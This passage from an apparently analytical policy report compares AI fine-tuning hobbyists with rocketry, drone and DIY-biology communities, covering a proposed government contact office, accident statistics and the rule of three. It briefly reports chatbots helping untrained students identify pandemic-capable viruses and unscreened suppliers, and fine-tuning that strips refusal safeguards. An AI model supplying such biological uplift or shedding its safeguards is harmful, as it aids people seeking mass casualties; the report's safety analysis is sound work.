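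CAISI could name a small team to deal with hobbyists, and publish an email address and a deadline for replies. The team could explain which rules apply to a project, and pass reports about faulty models to developers and hubs. It could also publish common questions and its answers, with names removed, to help other hobbyists. If one in every 1,000 of the almost two million models on Hugging Face in 2025 led to a question, the team would get about 2,000, or eight per working day for a year, which a few people could handle.

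A government contact point for hobbyists is probably the easiest measure to copy from the older hobbies, because it doesn't require a new licence, a count of hobbyists or any control over downloaded files. The British contact point answered quickly, but most of Eireiner's interviewees never used it. Canada's experience suggests that officials should approach hobbyists first, perhaps by inviting well-known makers of open-weight models to an annual meeting.

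### Objections to a contact office

Many hobbyists would see the office as surveillance. Their suspicion would be reasonable if CAISI also became the regulator under one of the three bills, because its advisers would then work alongside people who could punish those asking for advice. The office could accept questions under pseudonyms, delete personal details after a fixed period and state in advance what it would report to the police, such as a credible plan to hurt people. A written policy would be safer than an agent's friendly assurances, but a later administration could change it, so the strongest protection would be a legal limit on how the government could use the records.

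People who intend harm won't write to a government office, which seriously limits what voluntary cooperation can achieve. Cooperation is still useful because careful hobbyists damage safeguards by accident and notice faults in other people's models. The FBI also relied on careful hobbyists when it asked members of DIY biology labs to look out for suspicious newcomers. Fine-tuners are less able to do this, because they don't work beside newcomers as lab members do and see only what strangers choose to post.

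Advisers could be blamed if someone relied on their advice and a model later did harm. DIYbio's Ask a Biosafety Expert service closed because of the cost of liability insurance. A federal office wouldn't need to buy insurance, but it should still report test results without declaring models safe, and let the maker decide whether to publish the model.

An American office would also have little influence abroad. It could forward a report to Alibaba or Z.ai but couldn't make either company act, and hobbyists in other countries might not trust it. Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Commission could run similar contact points and share technical reports without sharing names.

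Nobody has shown that a contact office reduces accidents, even in Canada, where hobbyists praised the agency most. The arguments for having one are that it costs little and that trouble followed when officials and hobbyists didn't know each other. CAISI could try one for a year and publish how many questions and fault reports it received, how quickly it replied, and how many of the reported faults a developer or hub then fixed.

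## Accident records and people outside the clubs

Finding out whether a safety rule works requires counting both the accidents and how often people do the risky activity. None of the three hobbies has good figures for both. Rocketry comes closest, officials count drone sightings of uncertain quality, and DIY biology has hardly any figures.

### Launches, injuries and deaths in rocketry

The National Association of Rocketry's *Safety Information* claims 500 million launches for the hobby, though nobody counted them. Estes admits in *Is model rocketry safe* that the exact number is impossible to know, but attributes over 500 million launches since 1958 to its own motors. The association's old leaflet on sport rocketry puts the yearly total at more than 12 million.

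Injury figures are patchier. *Model rocket engine burn injuries* (Lynch, Bellian and colleagues, 1994) reports 18 burns from model rocket sets and motors in a federal database for 1975 to 1992. The national total was higher, because the database covers only a sample of hospital emergency departments and omits burns treated at home. Children aged 11 to 15 faced the greatest risk, often because they misused the products, and the researchers wanted a legal age limit.

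The leaflet's claim that no rocket flight had ever killed anyone is out of date. In 2015 an experienced Scout leader died at a rocketry camp in California. He and another adult had launched rockets side by side in a race, according to a letter to members from the National Association of Rocketry (2015). While he watched his own rocket, the other, about four feet long, came down without a parachute and hit him in the face. As far as the association knew, no members of either national body took part. It couldn't tell whether the flyers had followed the safety code or whether a club would have allowed the rocket to fly.

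In hobby rocketry, power lines have killed more people than falling rockets have. The National Association of Rocketry's *Safety in Sport Rocketry* (2013) counts five deaths in ten years of people trying to retrieve rockets from power lines. Its *Safety in High Power Rocketry* (2017) counts five such deaths in 15 years, none of them at a launch run by either national rocketry association. It also mentions several recent injuries from high-power rockets. The association may have missed accidents that nobody reported to it.

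### How failed flights changed the fire code

Deaths are too rare for rocketeers to learn much from them, so the association also studied failures that hurt nobody. In 2005 it reviewed 6,169 flights and found that 523, or 8.5 percent, had failed. It checked the result against two independent sets of records, covering 4,546 and 9,622 flights.

About three-quarters of the failures involved the recovery system, such as a parachute that never came out. Rockets with several motors failed about twice as often as simple ones. One local club, NOVAAR, later reviewed the cards flyers had filled in for 5,092 flights and classed 374 of the flights, or 7 percent, as unsafe.

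If 8.5 percent of 12 million flights failed, the hobby would have about a million failures a year. Small rockets in back gardens may fail less often than those at club launches, but the total would still be large. The low number of known injuries is therefore probably due more to people standing back and most rockets being light than to rockets working properly. A 40-pound rocket is dangerous even when its parachute opens. The association calculates that one landing at 30 feet per second has about 759 joules of energy, roughly as much as a bullet from a .357 Magnum.

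The 2005 study also explained one type of failure well enough to suggest a rule. A rocket's fins can't steer it until it is moving fast, so a rail guides it at first. If it leaves the rail at speed *v* in a crosswind of speed *w*, the air meets it at an angle of

arctan(*w*/*v*)

In a 10 mph wind, the angle of attack is about 13 degrees for a rocket leaving the rail at 45 mph and 9 degrees for one leaving at 60 mph. A larger angle moves the centre of pressure forward, which makes the rocket less stable. The forum post *NAR recommend "Safe practices"* reproduces the study committee's proposed rule that, in winds above 5 mph, the rail must be long enough for the rocket to leave at four times the wind speed. This would limit the angle to about 14 degrees.

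Within three years, the National Fire Protection Association used the study's findings to amend the national fire code's rules on rocket recovery, launch guidance, launch sites and the distance between spectators and rockets (*NFPA 1127*, 2008). In 2017 the rocketry association was still quoting the 8.5 percent failure rate, so its figures don't show whether the new rules reduced failures.

A single near miss can lead to advice much sooner. Lubliner (2024), in the safety notes that include *Launch Fever*, describes a rocket that fired off its nose cone on the launch pad while someone on a ladder was filing an access hole. Nobody was hurt. Lubliner, who chairs the association's safety committee, advised clubs to allow only launch preparation and disarming at the pad, and to send rockets back to the preparation area for repairs.

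### Drone sightings and confirmed collisions

The FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports* reports more than 100 sightings a month. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives 320 sightings for January to March 2026 and 601 for April to June. But there were 617 from April to June 2025, so the increase probably reflects warmer weather rather than a new danger.

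Some sightings may not involve a drone. In June 2026 an airline crew approaching Newark reported a possible drone, but the FAA and police found no evidence of one. Three days later a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet while approaching New York's JFK airport, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation cites a finding by Congress's audit office that the FAA can't verify whether reported objects are drones, partly because radar usually misses small ones.

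The Academy of Model Aeronautics (2015) found that only 27 of 764 FAA reports explicitly described a near miss, and ten recorded evasive action by the pilot. Several described objects above 20,000 feet. The academy wanted to defend hobbyists, and nearly half the reports didn't state whether the pilot had taken evasive action, so its count may be too low. But a later review of 3,714 reports also found that only a small percentage posed a safety risk, according to General Aviation News' *New report only a small percentage of drone reports pose safety risk* (2018). The FAA and the airline pilots' union took part in that review with the academy and DJI.

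Confirmed drone collisions are far rarer. Carey, in *NTSB Counts Three Confirmed And Three Suspected Drone Collisions*, reports that American accident investigators had found only six confirmed or suspected collisions since 2017, none of them fatal. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Drone Database*, which covers several countries, contains 12,593 reports and just over 20 confirmed or suspected collisions. Commercial UAV News explains that investigators look for debris, matching damage or flight data before they confirm a collision. This makes the confirmed cases reliable, though it could exclude a few real ones.

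In one confirmed case in September 2017, a DJI drone hit an Army helicopter about 300 feet above the sea near Staten Island. The helicopter had minor damage, according to the NTSB's *Inflight collision of UAS and helicopter*. Werfelman (2018), in *'Incomplete Knowledge'*, reports that the drone's operator had only a "cursory awareness" of the rules, including the requirement to keep the drone in sight.

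Another small drone made a three-by-six-inch hole in the wing of a firefighting plane near Los Angeles in January 2025. The plane landed safely. In *Busy airspace*, written for the US Forest Service, Avitt (2026) counts 218 drone sightings over wildfires that year, 184 of them over the Los Angeles fires. Fire managers have to ground their aircraft when a drone appears, so even a drone that hits nothing can let a fire spread. Avitt describes most of the operators as "criminal, careless or clueless". A club's guidelines might help the clueless operators, but only those who have heard of the club.

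These figures are a poor guide to home-built drones. A pilot who glimpses a drone can't tell who made it, and the drones in both of these collisions were consumer models.

### Community labs and the rule of three

Nobody publishes a comparable count of accidents in community labs. Mehlman and colleagues found no reports of dangerous lapses, but that is weaker evidence than a careful count that found none. Wexler and colleagues point out that there has been little research on how amateur biologists handle safety in practice.

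Even a true zero would prove less than it seems to. If each trial has a probability *p* of a serious accident, the chance of having none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule of three comes from finding the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians use 3/*n* as a 95 percent upper bound on the true rate because, if the rate were higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

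The volunteer directory DIYbiosphere lists 64 community labs. If all of them had operated for ten years without a serious accident, the 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate would be 3/640, or 0.47 percent per lab per year. At that rate, the 64 labs would still have a serious accident about once every three years. The real evidence is weaker, because some labs haven't been open for ten years and a lab could hide an accident.

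The same rule applies to the old rocketry leaflet. A record of no deaths in 500 million flights is compatible with a rate of one death per 167 million flights, or one every 14 years at 12 million flights a year. The death in 2015 therefore doesn't show that the hobby had become more dangerous.

A clean record is least useful for ruling out a rare catastrophe. To show that the risk was below one in a million per lab per year, 64 labs would need about 47,000 years without an accident. A risk that small could still matter. If each lab had a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting an outbreak that killed ten million people, the 64 labs together would cause an average of 640 deaths a year, although almost every year would have none. These numbers are invented, and the risk may be practically zero in a lab that handles only harmless organisms. But no plausible accident record could confirm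 that, especially as the tools keep changing.

### Careful members or effective rules

None of the five power-line deaths happened at a rocketry club launch, but this is weak evidence that the clubs improved safety, because most flights happen elsewhere. If each of the National Association of Rocketry's roughly 9,000 members made 50 flights a year, they would account for 450,000 flights, or about 4 percent of the estimated 12 million. Even if the clubs did nothing for safety, we would expect only about 0.2 of the five deaths to have happened at their launches.

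People also choose whether to join, and someone willing to pay dues, sit an exam and wait for an inspection is probably more careful than average to begin with. Clubs also tend to fly from large open fields, which have fewer power lines than a suburban street. The records can't separate the effects of these advantages from that of the safety code.

The National Association of Rocketry attributes almost all injuries to people who ignored basic precautions. This may be true, but investigators look for broken rules after accidents and seldom after safe flights. If flyers also break a rule on half of all safe flights, finding a broken rule after an accident is weak evidence that breaking it caused the accident. A better test would compare the same flyers' failure rates before and after a rule change, using records like NOVAAR's flight cards.

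### Josiah Zayner and the Las Vegas laboratory

A club's records leave out people who avoid the club, and a few of those people can shape how the public sees the whole hobby. In 2017 Josiah Zayner, who founded the kit company The Odin, injected himself on a livestream to try to disable his myostatin gene, which limits muscle growth, but his muscles didn't grow. The following year another biohacker livestreamed himself injecting a herpes treatment.

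Both men wanted an audience, so visibility did not prevent these experiments. Each was risking mainly his own health, which many people think an adult is entitled to do. The greater worry is that a viewer with less training might copy them, or that someone might try a similar treatment on a patient. Mehlman and colleagues report that Zayner suggested in 2019 that experimenters working with patients might consider doing so in countries with less oversight.

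In response to Zayner's injection, California legislators unanimously passed a law on gene therapy kits in 2019. It requires a label stating that a kit is not for self-administration. The warning might make a curious beginner hesitate, but Zayner, who ran a company that sold the equipment, would almost certainly have known this already.

In 2026 the authorities discovered an illegal laboratory in a house in Las Vegas, according to press reports. Whoever equipped it overcame the obstacles of money, equipment and permits without a community lab's help. The discovery weakens the assumption that a person needs an institution to set up a working biology laboratory, though it doesn't show that a hobbyist built this one or that anyone there could have made a weapon.

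### Hobby autopilots in war

People outside the clubs have also used drone hobbyists' work. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia and used them to attack bombers at several air bases. The news site 404 Media reported that the drones ran ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that hobbyists helped build. Chris Anderson, one of its founders, said he had started the project in his basement 18 years earlier.

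ArduPilot's code of conduct asks its developers not to knowingly help anyone turn the software into a weapon. They can refuse to answer a soldier's questions or add a feature for dropping bombs, but they can't withhold the software from an army, because the licence allows anyone to use it for any purpose. An army's engineers can also make their own changes to it.

Some contributors may approve of what Ukraine did, since it was defending itself against an invasion. But the Russian army and armed groups elsewhere can download the same files. The developers' code of conduct usefully governs what they do themselves, though it has almost no influence over what strangers do with the files.

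### Hands-on skill in biology

Biology may have a stronger natural barrier than drone software. Jefferson and colleagues argued in 2014 that people who worry about amateur bioweapons overlook tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by doing and can't fully write down. A biologist may need years of practice to handle tiny volumes of liquid reliably or to work out why an experiment failed. Other knowledge exists only in teams whose members have different specialities.

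Their best evidence comes from studies of iGEM, the student competition. The teams have experienced supervisors but still have to repeat many failed experiments. One student who had hoped to gain laboratory experience gave up after a few weeks because there wasn't enough time to learn the basics. If supervised students find it hard to engineer harmless bacteria, an amateur alone at home would presumably find it much harder to engineer a dangerous virus.

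By 2026 there were serious arguments that this barrier was weakening. Beginners can learn from trained biologists at community labs, and kits and free online courses teach some of the same material. AI can also answer questions that once required a supervisor. In an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training used chatbots and within an hour had identified four viruses capable of causing a pandemic and found suppliers that might not screen their orders. The research organisation RAND found that an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 could design DNA for a glowing protein, and the design passed a physical check in a laboratory.

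Both results concern planning and design, which are easier to test than practical skill, and neither shows that a beginner could grow a virus. Canadian scientists described in 2018 how they had built a horsepox virus from commercially ordered DNA, but they were experienced virologists, so their work is also weak evidence about amateurs. Still, o3 dates from 2025, and newer models are much better at giving technical help. A lack of tacit skill probably still stops most amateurs, but it would be risky to assume that it will stop all of them for another decade.

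Fine-tuning has much less of this protection, because one person can put the difficult steps into a program that others can run without understanding them. Someone who can't run the program can download a model that has already been fine-tuned.

### Who would notice a harmful model

The closest equivalent of an accident register for AI is the AI Incident Database, a public archive compiled largely from news reports. It is useful for harms that journalists hear about. But if a hobbyist finds that her cooking model will now give instructions for making poison, that near miss will probably never become news.

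California's law on advanced AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, and lets members of the public report them too. But its compute threshold excludes models small enough to fit on a gaming graphics card.

Even a well-run register would depend on somebody noticing the harm and tracing it to a model. After the helicopter collision in 2017, investigators found pieces of the drone and used them to identify its operator. The victim of a convincing fraudulent email has only the email to trace. A hacked company may find traces of the intruder, but the model that helped is on the intruder's computer. A person who discovers a sexual deepfake of herself has a better chance of tracing the model, since she knows that someone used AI and may find the adapter online. In most other cases the maker of the model would never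 hear about the harm.

Published models are easier to survey than drones because a hub lists all the public ones it hosts. Volunteers could test a random sample of fine-tuned models instead of waiting for reports. If 85 out of 1,000 refused far fewer harmful requests than their originals, the rate would be 8.5 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. The volunteers would have to ask the makers which changes were accidental, and some wouldn't answer. But they could repeat the survey each year to see whether accidental damage was becoming less common. Rocketry's published figures don't allow that kind of comparison over time.

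The rule of three also applies to these tests. If a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, it might still answer as many as 1 percent of similar ones. That is a good result for ordinary use, but a patient criminal with a private copy of the model can make thousands of requests.

### A few malicious users or many careless ones

Surveys of typical hobbyists are useful only if typical hobbyists cause most of the harm. Suppose 10,000 people fine-tune models, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of an accident that costs someone $1,000. Their accidents would cost an average of $100,000 a year. If one more person had a 10 percent chance per year of causing a $10 million cyberattack, that person would add an average of $1 million a year. Halving that person's chance of success would save $500,000 a year, ten times as much as halving everyone else's accident rate.

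The figures are made up, but they show why the answer depends on the type of harm. In rocketry, the conduct of ordinary flyers matters most because one bad flight can do only limited damage. The same is probably true of AI models that hobbyists damage by accident. For biological weapons and serious hacking, one capable and malicious person could matter more than thousands of careful ones, and that person is unlikely to join an association or read its rules.

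Well-meaning hobbyists can still help criminals, who can download an uncensored model that a hobbyist made for writing horror stories. A few prolific publishers, like the three accounts that 10a Labs identified, can supply a large share of such models. A hobbyist who publishes the first uncensored version of a model that is good at hacking may add a great deal to this supply, even if she tested it carefully and described it honestly, while even a careless hobbyist adds almost nothing if she keeps her model at home.
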